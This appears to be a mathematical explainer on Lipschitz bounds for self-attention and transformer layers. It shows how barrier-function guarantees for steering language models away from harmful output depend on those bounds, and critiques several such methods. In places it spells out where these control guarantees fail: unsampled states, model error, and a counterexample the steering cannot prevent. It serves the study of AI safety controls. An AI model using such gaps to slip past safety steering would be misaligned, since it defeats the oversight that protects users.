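# Lipschitz bounds for self-attention and transformer layers, and their role in barrier guarantees for language models

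## Background: Lipschitz constants, transformer layers and barrier functions

A language model computes its output using hidden states, long vectors that change from layer to layer and from token to token. Barrier functions, which control engineers use to show that a car or robot stays safe, might also be used to prove that these hidden states never leave a region marked as safe. Such a proof mainly requires knowing how much the network's output can change when its input changes slightly. The usual measure of this is the Lipschitz constant, but the standard attention layer has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs.

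### Lipschitz constants

A function f is Lipschitz continuous if some number K satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K·|x − y| for every pair of inputs x and y. The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant of f. For a function of one variable, it is the steepest slope of any straight line through two points of the graph, or the limit of such slopes if no line reaches it. For example, the function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends. It is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

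The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line. Since |x² − y²| = |x + y|·|x − y|, the slope between two points has size |x + y|, which grows without limit. On the interval from −3 to 3, |x + y| never exceeds 6, so the constant there is 6. On the interval from −R to R, it is 2R. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) gives the example of √|x|, which becomes infinitely steep at zero and so has no Lipschitz constant on any interval around zero, even a bounded one. Attention behaves like x² in that it has a Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded, but the constant depends on the bound.

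A function's Lipschitz constant depends on which inputs it covers. A global constant holds for all pairs of inputs, a constant on a set holds for pairs from that set, and a local constant gives the rate of change at a single input. For x², the local constant at 1 is 2, the constant on the interval from −3 to 3 is 6, and there is no global constant. Experiments usually measure local constants at sampled inputs. The largest of these measurements is a lower bound on the constant of a region that contains the samples, but proving a guarantee requires an upper bound.

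For functions that take vectors to vectors, the role of the slope is played by the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Its spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's Euclidean length. The local Lipschitz constant at an input is the spectral norm of the Jacobian there. On an open convex set, the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable map is the supremum of this norm over the set. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, state this identity for connected open sets, but connectedness is not enough because the proof follows the straight line between two inputs, which has to stay inside the set. For example, on a flat ring with inner radius 1, cut open along one ray, the angle around the ring has a gradient of norm at most 1 everywhere. Yet two points on opposite sides of the cut can be arbitrarily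 close while their angles differ by nearly a full turn. The error does not affect the cases that matter here, balls and boxes, because they are convex, but a learned safe region may not be convex.

The Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the individual constants when one function feeds into another, and at most their sum when two functions are added. The constant of a matrix is its spectral norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives constants of 1 for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and ½ for softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Some earlier papers gave 1 for softmax. The product rule can greatly overestimate the constant. For example, if one matrix stretches the horizontal direction tenfold and the next stretches the vertical direction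 tenfold, the rule gives 100, although together they stretch no vector by more than a factor of 10. Multiplying two functions of the same input has no comparable rule unless their values can also be bounded. For example, x has constant 1, but x² has no finite constant on the real line.

A Lipschitz constant depends on how distance is measured. For a sequence of n vectors, one option is the Euclidean norm over the whole sequence, the square root of the sum of all squared token lengths, which Castin and colleagues use. Another is the maximum token length, under which a change is large only if some single token moves far. For example, a map that replaces every vector in the sequence with a copy of the first has constant 1 in the maximum norm but √n in the Euclidean norm, because moving the first input token moves all n output tokens. With 10,000 tokens, the two constants differ by a factor of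 100. In general, multiplying a map's constant in one norm by √n gives an upper bound on its constant in the other. Comparing two published bounds therefore requires checking which norm each uses. A barrier function that depends on a single token's hidden state needs a bound on how far that token can move.

### What a transformer layer computes

A transformer replaces each of the n tokens in a text with a vector of width d, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, written h. After the last layer, the model normalises the vectors and multiplies them by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

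Tokens exchange information only in the attention part of a layer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the form that most models still build on, dot-product self-attention. Each input vector xᵢ yields a query W_Q xᵢ and a key W_K xᵢ, both of some dimension k. The score of token j for token i is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by √k. The division is there because the dot product of two vectors with k independent components of variance 1 has variance k, and large scores would push the softmax into a range where it hardly responds to changes. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output for token i is the weighted average of all tokens, multiplied by a value matrix V. With the query and key matrices and the scaling gathered into one matrix, A = W_KᵀW_Q/√k, the whole operation is

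f(X)ᵢ = V · Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ = exp(xᵢᵀAᵀxⱼ) / Σₘ exp(xᵢᵀAᵀxₘ).

Here X stands for the sequence x₁, …, xₙ, and R will stand for an upper bound on the length of any xᵢ.

For example, suppose the vectors are single numbers, with A = V = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Token 1 has scores of 1 and 0, which give weights of about 0.73 and 0.27 and an output of about 0.73. Token 2 has two scores of 0, so its weights are equal and its output is 0.5. Increasing x₁ changes both the scores and the values being averaged, because the input enters as query, key and value, and these multiply one another.

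Models that generate text use masked self-attention, in which token i averages only over tokens 1 to i, so later tokens cannot influence it. They also run several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combine their outputs linearly. The original transformer had a width of 512 and eight heads of dimension 64.

The second part of a layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), treats each token separately. In the original design it is a matrix, a ReLU and another matrix, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the two matrices' spectral norms. Many recent models use a gated MLP instead. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) describes the version in Llama-3, a family of open-weight models. It applies two matrices to the same input, passes one result through a smooth activation function, multiplies the two results coordinate by coordinate, and applies a final matrix.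 This is again a product of two functions of one input, so a gated MLP, like x², generally has a finite Lipschitz constant only on bounded inputs.

Two further ingredients hold the parts together. A residual connection adds the input of each part to its output, so that the part computes a correction and not a replacement. Normalisation rescales each token's vector. The common variant RMSNorm divides the vector by its length, multiplies it by √d and then applies a learned scale to each coordinate; the older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates and also adds a learned shift at the end. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each residual addition. Most current models normalise before each part, an arrangement that goes by the name of pre-norm, and *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) writes such a layer in two lines:

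H = X + Attention(norm(X))

X′ = H + MLP(norm(H))

Normalisation makes bounded inputs a realistic assumption for attention. If the learned scales are all 1 and d is 4,096, every vector that reaches the attention formula has length 64, whatever the user typed, so R = 64. Castin and colleagues point out that one can instead fold the scales into the attention matrices and set R = 1. The matrices A and V then grow to compensate, so a small R alone does not imply that the layer has a small Lipschitz constant.

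In the two equations, only the inputs of attention and the MLP are normalised. The running sum X, to which each part adds its correction, is not, and its vectors can grow from layer to layer. Researchers usually record this sum as the hidden state. For instance, Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measures it after each layer and before normalisation. A bound on the inputs to attention is therefore not yet a bound on h.

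### Safe sets and barrier functions

A barrier function b assigns a number to every state h, and the safe set consists of all states with b(h) ≥ 0. This set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it never leaves. A barrier guarantee is a proof that the safe set is forward invariant.

Specifying which states are allowed is easier than keeping a system within them. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state the specification permits, from a safe set inside it where the system can remain. In their running example, a car on a race track that is heading for the edge at full speed still satisfies the specification but can no longer avoid leaving the track, so the set of safe positions shrinks as speed rises. A similar distinction applies to language models. Tran, Verma and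 colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, use a trained classifier of hidden states as b. However accurate it is, the classifier defines only a constraint set, and whether the hidden states stay in that set depends on how they move.

If the state moves continuously in time, one can test invariance at the border alone. In the 1940s Nagumo proved that a set of this kind is invariant exactly when b does not decrease at any point where b = 0, provided that the gradient of b does not vanish there. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe how later work extended this to a condition on the whole safe set. To demand db/dt ≥ 0 everywhere would be far too strict, since the state could then never move closer to the border than it already is. The modern condition lets b fall, but more slowly the closer it is to zero:

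db/dt ≥ −α·b(h), with a constant α > 0.

If b obeys this inequality, it can shrink no faster than exponentially. Its value at time t is at least e^(−αt) times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. The general theory allows any strictly increasing function of b that is zero at zero, but the linear case is enough here.

For example, suppose the state is a single number h, with α = 1 and b(h) = 1 − h, so that every h up to 1 is safe. The condition is then dh/dt ≤ 1 − h. The state may move towards the border at a speed of up to 0.8 at h = 0.2 but only 0.1 at h = 0.9, and at the border, h = 1, it must stop or turn back. A state that starts at 0 and always moves as fast as the condition allows is at 0.63 after one unit of time and 0.95 after three, but never reaches 1.

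Language models run in discrete steps, though. A step map F takes the current state to the next one, and a step may be a layer, a token or a whole turn of dialogue. If the step is a token, the next state also depends on which token the model samples, so F is a function of the current state only once that token is fixed, and a guarantee has to cover every token the model might sample.

In discrete time Nagumo's border test no longer suffices, as Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, note. Keep b(h) = 1 − h and take F(h) = 2 − h. The border point 1 stays where it is, so the test finds nothing wrong, but F sends 0.5 to 1.5 and every other interior point out of the safe set too. A continuous path would have to cross the border on its way out; a step can jump over it. The condition must therefore hold at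 every safe state:

b(F(h)) ≥ (1 − γ)·b(h), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Invariance follows by induction. If b is at least zero now, it is at least zero after the next step, and after t steps it is at least (1 − γ)ᵗ times its initial value. If γ = 0.5 and h starts at 0.2, b starts at 0.8 and can fall no lower than 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 over the next three steps, so h can rise no higher than 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. A smaller γ lowers these limits on h. At γ = 1, the condition only requires the next state to be safe.

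If the continuous condition holds throughout an interval of length Δt, the discrete condition holds between the interval's endpoints with γ = 1 − e^(−αΔt). For α = 1 and Δt = 1, γ is about 0.63.

The margin is the amount by which a value exceeds the minimum that a condition requires. In the example with γ = 0.5, if F moves the state from 0.2 to 0.5, then b falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The condition requires b to be at least 0.4 after the move, so the margin is 0.1.

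A control barrier function is a barrier function for a system with an input u that one can choose. At each safe state, at least one available input must satisfy the barrier condition. A controller can then keep the planned input if it meets the condition and otherwise replace it with the nearest one that does. Let F(h, u) = h + u, with γ = 0.5 as before. At h = 0.8, a planned input of 0.3 would carry the state to 1.1, outside the safe set, so the controller reduces the input to 0.1. This one-dimensional case is easy, but Wang and colleagues observe that in general the discrete version is a harder optimisation problem than the continuous one. When the input enters the continuous dynamics linearly, the continuous condition is linear in u, and an efficient solver can handle it in real time. The discrete condition instead contains b(F(h, u)), and the resulting problem is usually not even convex.

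## Where a barrier argument uses a Lipschitz bound

Papers on barrier functions usually assume that the dynamics are locally Lipschitz, meaning that every state has some neighbourhood on which they have a finite Lipschitz constant. The constant may differ between neighbourhoods, and nobody has to know its value. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018), for example, makes this assumption to obtain a unique solution from each starting state. A barrier argument needs a numerical Lipschitz bound when the system moves in finite steps, when someone has checked the barrier condition only at sample points, or when the proof relies on a simplified model of the dynamics. If that bound is too large, the argument cannot establish safety.

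### Unique solutions in continuous time

A differential equation can have several solutions from the same starting point if its right-hand side is continuous but too steep. An example is

dx/dt = 2√max(x, 0), with safe set x ≤ 0 and b(x) = −x.

The right-hand side is zero throughout the safe set, so b does not change there and the condition db/dt ≥ −α·b holds. One solution starting at x = 0 stays there forever. But x(t) = t² also starts at 0, and its derivative 2t equals 2√(t²), so it solves the same equation and leaves the safe set immediately. Infinitely many other solutions stay at 0 for some time and then leave along the same curve, shifted in time.

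This system also passes Nagumo's border test, since b has gradient −1 and does not decrease at the border. Maghenem and Sanfelice (2019), in *Sufficient conditions for forward invariance and contractivity in hybrid inclusions*, explain that without unique solutions, the test proves only that at least one solution from each safe state stays in the set. Their counterexample is a point in the plane that moves right at constant speed while its height x₂ changes at the rate √|x₂|. The safe set is x₂ ≤ 0, and the path (t, t²/4) leaves it.

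The slope of 2√x is 1/√x, which becomes infinite at the border. If the dynamics instead had a Lipschitz constant K near the border and a speed of zero on it, a state at distance x outside could move away at a speed of at most Kx. Getting from distance δ to distance x would then take at least ln(x/δ)/K. This time grows without limit as δ shrinks, so for any finite K, a state on the border could never move outside. For 2√x, the same trip takes √x − √δ, which stays finite as δ shrinks.

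The proof also works without a Lipschitz assumption if the barrier condition holds on a neighbourhood of the safe set and not just on the set itself. In the part of the neighbourhood outside the set, b is negative, so −α·b is positive and the condition makes b increase. A solution that left the set would have a last moment with b = 0, followed by an interval with b < 0. It would therefore need b to fall below zero while the derivative of b was positive, which is impossible. The square-root example fails this stronger condition because at x > 0, db/dt is −2√x, whereas the condition requires at least αx.

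Maghenem and Sanfelice prove that it is enough for b not to decrease just outside the set. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019), in *Characterizing Safety*, allow b to decrease there if it does so slowly enough. For instance, if dx/dt = x and b(x) = x, every negative state moves further from the safe set x ≥ 0, but no state that starts in the set leaves it. They also give an example in which the dynamics are smooth and the argument still fails. Let dx/dt = −1 and b(x) = x³. On the safe set x ≥ 0, db/dt = −3x² = −3b^(2/3), so b satisfies the general form of the barrier condition, with 3b^(2/3) in place of α·b. The state still leaves the set, at constant speed, because b^(2/3) is infinitely steep at zero. The linear condition db/dt ≥ −α·b rules the example out, because −3x² ≥ −αx³ fails for every positive x below 3/α.

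The linear condition also keeps the proof valid for states that start strictly inside the safe set, even where solutions are not unique. While the state is in the set, b can shrink no faster than exponentially, so no solution that starts with b above zero can reach the border in finite time. In the square-root example, only a solution that starts at x = 0 can leave the set.

The regularity assumption has to cover both the controller and the system it controls. A controller that solves an optimisation problem at every state may not vary smoothly with the state. *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (2023) points out that the combined system can then have several solutions, some of which leave the safe set, and recommends the conditions of Konda and colleagues as a remedy.

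Attention itself meets the assumption easily. In the continuous model of a deep transformer, t stands for depth and each token moves at the velocity that attention gives it:

dxᵢ/dt = V · Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ.

The right-hand side is built from exponentials, sums, products and division by a sum of exponentials, which is never zero, so it is smooth. Its Jacobian is therefore continuous and bounded on every ball, which makes the dynamics locally Lipschitz and the solutions unique.

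The solution of a locally Lipschitz differential equation can become infinite in finite time. For example, the solution of dx/dt = x² starting from x = 1 is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. This cannot happen with attention, because a weighted average of tokens is never longer than the longest token. Each token's speed is therefore at most ‖V‖ times the largest token length, where ‖V‖ is the spectral norm of V, so the largest length grows by a factor of at most e^(‖V‖t) in time t. The bound does not depend on the query–key matrix A, which affects only the weights.

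Castin, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Perspective on the Dynamics of Deep Transformers*, prove a much more general version of this result. They allow infinitely many tokens, several heads, masking and matrices that change with depth, and they show that a unique solution exists whenever the initial tokens all lie in some bounded region. Their model leaves out the MLP and the normalisation. They also show that without the bound, the variance of the tokens can become infinite in finite time. If the tokens follow a Gaussian distribution centred at zero, with the query and key matrices equal to the identity and V equal to 0.1 times the identity, a direction with initial variance 1 has variance 1/(1 − 0.2t), which is infinite at t = 5. The argument from averages does not apply here because a Gaussian has no longest token, but a real prompt is finite and so always has one.

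These existence results hold even when the Lipschitz constant is large. *Global Convergence in Training Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) proves existence and uniqueness for a transformer model from Lipschitz continuity in a small region around the starting state. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) notes that attention's Lipschitz constant depends exponentially on the radius of the inputs, but any finite constant is enough for uniqueness. The standard theory stops working only when the layer is changed quite drastically. For example, *Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe* (2025) studies a limit in which each token attends only to the token with the highest score. The velocity then jumps whenever the highest-scoring token changes, so the paper proves uniqueness separately, under conditions on the initial tokens.

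### Finite steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so its hidden states change in discrete steps. *Flowing Through Layers* (2025) connects the two settings by treating each of N layers as a step of length 1/N along a continuous path. It shows that if the layer's velocity function has a Lipschitz constant L, the discrete states approach the continuous path as N grows.

If the speed never exceeds v, a textbook bound on the distance between the discrete and continuous states at t = 1 is v(e^L − 1)/(2N), which grows exponentially with L for a fixed N. With 32 layers and v = 1, the bound is 0.027 for L = 1 but 344 for L = 10. The second bound is vacuous, since neither path can be longer than 1. *Flowing Through Layers* justifies its assumption on the grounds that the components of a layer typically have bounded Lipschitz constants, but for dot-product attention this is true only on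 bounded inputs.

It is usually better to bound the change in b directly. Let Δ = F(h) − h be the step, and suppose that someone has verified the barrier condition only to first order, meaning with b replaced by its tangent plane at h:

∇b(h)·Δ ≥ −γ·b(h).

The exact value of b after the step is

b(h + Δ) = b(h) + ∇b(h)·Δ + ∫₀¹ [∇b(h + sΔ) − ∇b(h)]·Δ ds.

If the gradient of b has Lipschitz constant M along the step, the difference in square brackets has length at most M·s·|Δ|, so the integral is no lower than −½M|Δ|². Therefore

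b(F(h)) ≥ (1 − γ)·b(h) − ½M|Δ|².

The last term is the most that the tangent-plane approximation can lose.

For example, let the safe set be the unit disc, with b(h) = 1 − |h|², and let a state at (1, 0) take a step of (0, 0.5). The step is tangent to the circle, so ∇b·Δ = 0 and the first-order condition holds. But the new state is (1, 0.5), where b = −0.25. Here M = 2, so the formula gives a loss of exactly 0.25. Halving the step quarters the loss, which is why the problem disappears in continuous time.

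To make up for the loss, one can require ∇b(h)·Δ ≥ −γ·b(h) + ½M|Δ|². This needs a finite M, which a trained barrier function may not have. If b is a ReLU network, its gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so M does not exist. For smooth networks, M exists on bounded sets but is hard to bound. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, knew of no general method for bounding it except sampling, which can miss the steepest point.

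If the next state is available, one can evaluate b(F(h)) directly, without M. The remainder matters mainly when a method uses the tangent plane to choose a correction, as Tran and colleagues do over a full step of length 1. Evaluating b again after the correction would show whether it worked in that case, but would not prove that it always works.

Ravula and Ramesh (2026) tested such a scheme in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*. They compressed the state of a seven-joint robot arm into seven numbers and trained a network B to be positive where the arm was clear of an obstacle. A planner proposed steps towards a goal, ignoring the obstacle. Whenever a step violated B(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·B(current), a correction moved it along the gradient of B by an amount calculated from B's tangent plane, up to a cap. A separate geometric simulator checked the finished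 plans for collisions.

With one fixed obstacle and 500 test cases per setting, the share of collision-free plans fell from 88.2% at γ = 0 to 82.0% at γ = 0.2 and 58.4% at γ = 1. Ravula and Ramesh attribute the decline to larger steps, for which the tangent plane is a poor approximation. That is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate this effect, because a larger γ also lets the arm come closer to the border of an imperfectly learned barrier, and a step that is safe in the compressed space can become an unsafe motion of the real arm. The share of plans that both reached the goal and avoided the obstacle was highest at γ = 0.2, at 75.6%. At γ = 0, the strictest setting, the planner had to correct 90.8% of its steps and often failed to reach the goal.

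### From samples to a region

A discrete barrier argument does not require F to be continuous if the barrier condition has been checked at every safe state, because the induction that proves invariance uses only that inequality. In practice one can check only finitely many states, so the argument also needs a way to extend the inequality to the rest.

Write the margin at a state h as

q(h) = b(F(h)) − (1 − γ)·b(h),

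so that the condition is q(h) ≥ 0. Suppose that every state in the safe set lies within a distance r of some sample; call r the sample spacing. Let L_b and L_F be Lipschitz constants of b and F on the states concerned, including those to which F leads. For a state h whose nearest sample is h′,

|q(h) − q(h′)| ≤ |b(F(h)) − b(F(h′))| + (1 − γ)·|b(h) − b(h′)| ≤ L_b·L_F·r + (1 − γ)·L_b·r.

The condition therefore holds throughout the region if the margin at every sample is at least

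L_b·(L_F + 1 − γ)·r.

With L_b = 1, γ = 0.5 and a spacing of 0.1, the margin must be at least 0.25 if L_F = 2 and at least 10.05 if L_F = 100.

Rescaling b does not help, because multiplying b by 10 multiplies both the margin and L_b by 10. In fact one can eliminate b and find the coarsest spacing that could ever work. Let b_max be the largest value of b, and consider the sample nearest to the state where b takes that value. There b is at least b_max − L_b·r, and after the step it is at most b_max, so the margin at this sample is at most γ·b_max + (1 − γ)·L_b·r. Comparing this with the required margin gives L_b·L_F·r ≤ γ·b_max. Finally, b is zero at the border, so b_max is at most L_b times the radius ρ of the largest ball that fits inside the safe set. Hence

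r ≤ γρ/L_F.

For γ = 0.5, the samples can be at most ρ/4 apart if L_F = 2, and at most ρ/200 apart if L_F = 100.

In high dimensions, even the milder of these requirements is impractical. Covering a ball of radius ρ in d dimensions with balls of radius r takes at least (ρ/r)^d of them, because a ball's volume is proportional to the d-th power of its radius. The number of samples is therefore at least (L_F/γ)^d. With L_F/γ = 4, that is 16 samples in two dimensions and about 10^2466 in 4,096 dimensions, a common width for hidden states. Attention lets every token's next state depend on the others, so the step map may have to cover a whole sequence. The dimension is then n·d, and the minimum number of samples is larger still. The bound stops growing with dimension only if L_F ≤ γ, which means that every step brings neighbouring states closer together.

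Robey and colleagues worked out the continuous-time version of this argument for learned barrier functions. Their data are trajectories on which a human or automatic expert keeps a system safe. They require the barrier function to exceed a positive margin at safe samples and to lie below a negative margin at samples in a layer surrounding the safe region. At each safe sample, the function must also satisfy the condition on db/dt with a further margin, using the expert's control input. If the sample spacing is no greater than each margin divided by the relevant local Lipschitz constant, all three properties extend from the samples to the regions around them, and the learned function is a valid control barrier function.

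The margins can conflict when safe and unsafe samples are close together, because the function must then drop steeply from the positive margin to the negative one. A steep drop raises the Lipschitz constant, which requires finer sampling. Robey and colleagues resolve this by leaving a buffer zone in which the function may take any value, but this makes the certified safe set smaller.

They tested all the conditions on a system with two state variables. The safe samples were spaced about 0.017 apart, the margin on db/dt was 0.01, and the region was a ring with radii of about 0.13 and 0.47. By area alone, covering that ring takes at least 720 samples. They used the gradient norm at each sample as the Lipschitz constant for the ball around it, but the gradient may be larger elsewhere in the ball. The difference is probably small for a smooth function sampled this finely, but a strict proof would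 also need a bound on the second derivatives.

Robey and colleagues acknowledge the exponential dependence on dimension but argue that expert trajectories concentrate on the part of the state space that matters, so the rest need not be covered. For the same argument to work for a language model, its hidden states would have to occupy only a thin part of the 4,096-dimensional space. A guarantee would also need a proof that no prompt leads outside that part. Ravula and Ramesh encountered a similar problem with a barrier trained on the steps of a planner that ignored obstacles. When obstacles had random positions and sizes, the corrected planner moved into states that the training data represented poorly, and at best 33.0% of its plans succeeded.

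Checking every prompt would make a Lipschitz constant unnecessary. This is possible in principle because text is discrete, but it is impractical because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^50 prompts of length ten.

### Model error

A proof about a large system often uses a smaller model of it and must then account for the difference between the two. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, consider an encoder E that compresses a state h into a shorter vector z = E(h), and a simplified step map G that predicts how z changes. One designs the controller and the barrier function b for the simplified system, where verification takes less computation, and then has to determine how much of the guarantee carries over to the real system.

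The answer depends on the prediction error. Suppose that for every state in the region under study,

|E(F(h)) − G(E(h))| ≤ ε,

so that stepping first and compressing afterwards gives nearly the same result as compressing first and predicting. Suppose also that b has Lipschitz constant L and satisfies the discrete barrier condition for G. Then

b(E(F(h))) ≥ b(G(E(h))) − Lε ≥ (1 − γ)·b(E(h)) − Lε.

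So each step can lower b(E(h)) by an extra Lε. If b(E(h)) is at least −Lε/γ before a step, then after the step it is at least −(1 − γ)Lε/γ − Lε, which equals −Lε/γ. The set where b(E(h)) ≥ −Lε/γ is therefore forward invariant, although the set where b(E(h)) ≥ 0 may not be.

For example, with L = 1 and ε = 0.05, the guaranteed level is −0.1 if γ = 0.5 and −0.5 if γ = 0.1. A smaller γ makes the barrier condition stricter but weakens the result, because the system recovers more slowly from each error and the errors accumulate. In continuous time, Lutkus and colleagues compare velocities instead of next states and obtain a guaranteed level of −Lε/α.

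The theorem is useful only if the barrier condition also holds on the enlarged set, where b can be as low as −Lε/γ, and every state in that set is actually safe. The encoder can make this harder by mapping a safe state and an unsafe one to the same z. Any barrier function on the compressed space then has the same value for both, and that z must therefore be treated as unsafe. The continuous-time version also requires the enlarged set to be closed and bounded, so that the solution exists for all future time.

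The most demanding assumption is that ε bounds the error at every state in the region. Training minimises the average error over the data, and testing gives the largest error among the states tested. Extending either result to a bound for the whole region requires the covering argument again. If L_E and L_G are the Lipschitz constants of E and G, the error can grow by at most L_E·(L_F + L_G)·r within distance r of a sample. The estimate of ε therefore depends on L_F, the Lipschitz constant of the real system, which using a simplified model seemed to avoid.

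Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, applied the theorem to a simulated drone that carries a load on a rod through a gate. They compressed 16 state variables into eight and used a linear model for the motion of the compressed state. Three linear barrier functions represented vertical clearance, sideways clearance and the energy of the swinging load. Over 547 test steps near the gate, the largest prediction error was 2.46. For vertical clearance, an error of this size required a margin of about 2.69, but the controller enforced only 0.36. The margins for the other two barriers were too small by 1.48 and 0.67, so the theorem certified none of the three. The vertical barrier function had a Lipschitz constant of only about 1.1, so reducing it would not have solved the problem. Since 2.46 is only the largest error observed, the true shortfall may be greater.

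The drone still passed the gate in all five trials when their controller evaluated each barrier at the worst point of a set of possible states, compared with one trial in five when it used only the estimated state and two in five when it subtracted a fixed margin. Five trials are few, but the fixed margin may have done badly because the difference between the value at the estimated state and the worst value in the set varied by up to a factor of 12 among the three barriers. A margin of the form L·r has the same weakness, because it applies the steepest rate of change to every direction. Following a whole set of states through the network can give tighter bounds, but it takes more computation.

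Attention is smooth, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant on every bounded set and easily satisfies the regularity assumption at the start of a barrier paper. But smoothness alone doesn't determine whether that constant is 3 or 10^30, and a proof that covers finite steps, unsampled states or model error depends on its size.

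## Barrier methods for language models and what their theorems assume

In existing barrier methods for language models, one step is a layer, a decoded token or a turn of dialogue. None of their theorems contains a numerical Lipschitz constant. The layer method requires only smoothness because it treats depth as continuous. The token method replaces the transformer with an equation in which the controller determines everything, and the dialogue theorem applies to a learned model of the conversation. Each method also relies on a trained score to separate harmful from harmless text, and the experiments suggest that errors in this score matter at least as much as errors in the dynamics.

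### Layers as time

Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, follow the tokens of one prompt through a network's layers. They use the continuous model in which attention gives each token a velocity, add the MLP, and normalise every token after every layer, which keeps it on a fixed ellipsoid. They also change the architecture so that a controller chooses the velocity u of the first token at every depth, while the trained layers determine how tokens 2 to n move. The first token therefore acts like a prompt prefix that changes with depth.

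The barrier function depends only on the last token, from which the model predicts the next word. Let c(xₙ) be a toxicity score for the sentence that results from adding the predicted word to the prompt, and let γ be the highest acceptable score. Then

b(X) = γ − c(xₙ).

The controller cannot change b directly. It moves x₁, which changes the attention output at token n, and that output is part of the velocity of xₙ. In the same way, a car's accelerator changes its speed, and its position only through its speed. The standard remedy is a second barrier function,

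b₁ = db/dt + α·b.

As long as b₁ ≥ 0, b satisfies the ordinary barrier condition. The controller must therefore keep b₁ nonnegative, which it can do by ensuring db₁/dt ≥ −α₁·b₁ for some α₁ > 0. This inequality does contain u. The safe set S consists of the states where both b and b₁ are at least zero.

The theorem needs two conditions on an open region D that contains S. First, the gradient of c must be nonzero at every state in D outside the interior of S. Second, at every state in D, small movements of the first token must be able to change the last token's velocity in every direction along its ellipsoid (the steering condition). If both hold, some u always satisfies the inequality for b₁. A corollary drops the steering condition, on the grounds that it holds for almost every choice of the query, key and value matrices.

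For a single attention head, the derivative of the last token's attention output with respect to the first token is

Pₙ₁ · V · (I + (x₁ − x̄)·xₙᵀAᵀ), with x̄ = Σⱼ Pₙⱼ xⱼ.

Silvestre and colleagues show that, for a fixed state, the set of matrices that make this derivative singular has measure zero. But this set differs between states, and with infinitely many states the sets together can include every matrix. Similarly, the condition a ≠ y excludes only one value of a for each number y, but no a satisfies it for every y.

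The steering condition also fails somewhere in S for every choice of matrices, unless S is empty. Take any state in S, hold tokens 2 to n fixed, and let x₁ range over its whole ellipsoid. This leaves b unchanged, because b depends only on xₙ. The ellipsoid is closed and bounded, so b₁ reaches a maximum at some position of x₁, and the state with x₁ in that position also belongs to S. At this maximum, small movements of x₁ do not change b₁ to first order. If the gradient of c at xₙ is not zero, there is therefore a direction in which the first token cannot push the last one. If the gradient is zero, b₁ does not depend on x₁, so every position of x₁ gives a state in S, and the same argument works with any one component of the last token's velocity in place of b₁.

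This failure reflects a real limit on what one token can do. In a simple counterexample, four tokens lie on a circle, with equal attention weights, V equal to the identity and no MLP. Each token pulls the last one towards itself with a strength of ¼ times the sine of the angle between them. The last token starts 0.05 radians short of the toxicity threshold, and tokens 2 and 3 lie about a quarter-turn ahead of it, on the toxic side. They pull it towards the threshold at a speed of about 0.5. The first token can pull back at no more than 0.25, so the last token crosses the threshold after about 0.2 units of time, whatever the controller does. With α = 10 and the first token in its best position, b₁ is about −0.25 + 10·0.05 = 0.25, so the starting state belongs to S. Small changes to the matrices do not alter the outcome, so the example is not a measure-zero exception, and the corollary does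 not hold as stated.

*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) uses the same first-token control but makes a narrower claim. It notes that the set of exceptional matrices can differ from state to state, and requires checking the steering condition for each trained model on the region where the model will operate. The guarantee holds only while the state stays in that region and does not cover prompts that start outside the required initial set.

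The Lipschitz assumption holds here because the velocities are smooth and the ellipsoids are closed and bounded. For a real network with finitely many layers, Silvestre and colleagues show that a layer of step size τ deviates from the continuous path by at most a constant times τ², but they do not estimate the constant. In pre-norm models, the running sum is not normalised, so the hidden states do not stay on ellipsoids.

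The theorem also requires the toxicity score c to be twice continuously differentiable, but the sentence's toxicity can jump when another word overtakes the predicted word in the ranking. Silvestre and colleagues propose replacing a less regular classifier with a smooth approximation. However, any continuous approximation of a jump from 0.1 to 0.9 is wrong by at least 0.4 somewhere near the jump. Averaging the toxicity over all possible next words would give a smooth function, but a low average does not guarantee that each sampled sentence is harmless.

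Even a corrected theorem would cover only one pass through the layers. The model starts another pass from a new state after each new word, and nothing in the argument guarantees that this state is in S. Silvestre and colleagues leave the controller's design to later work and report no experiments.

### Decoded tokens

Tran and colleagues count each generated token as a step. Their method, BarrierSteer, reads the hidden state of the current token at layer 20, evaluates several trained barrier functions b₁, …, b_K on it, and may change it before the remaining layers process it. To avoid handling K constraints separately, they combine them into one smooth function:

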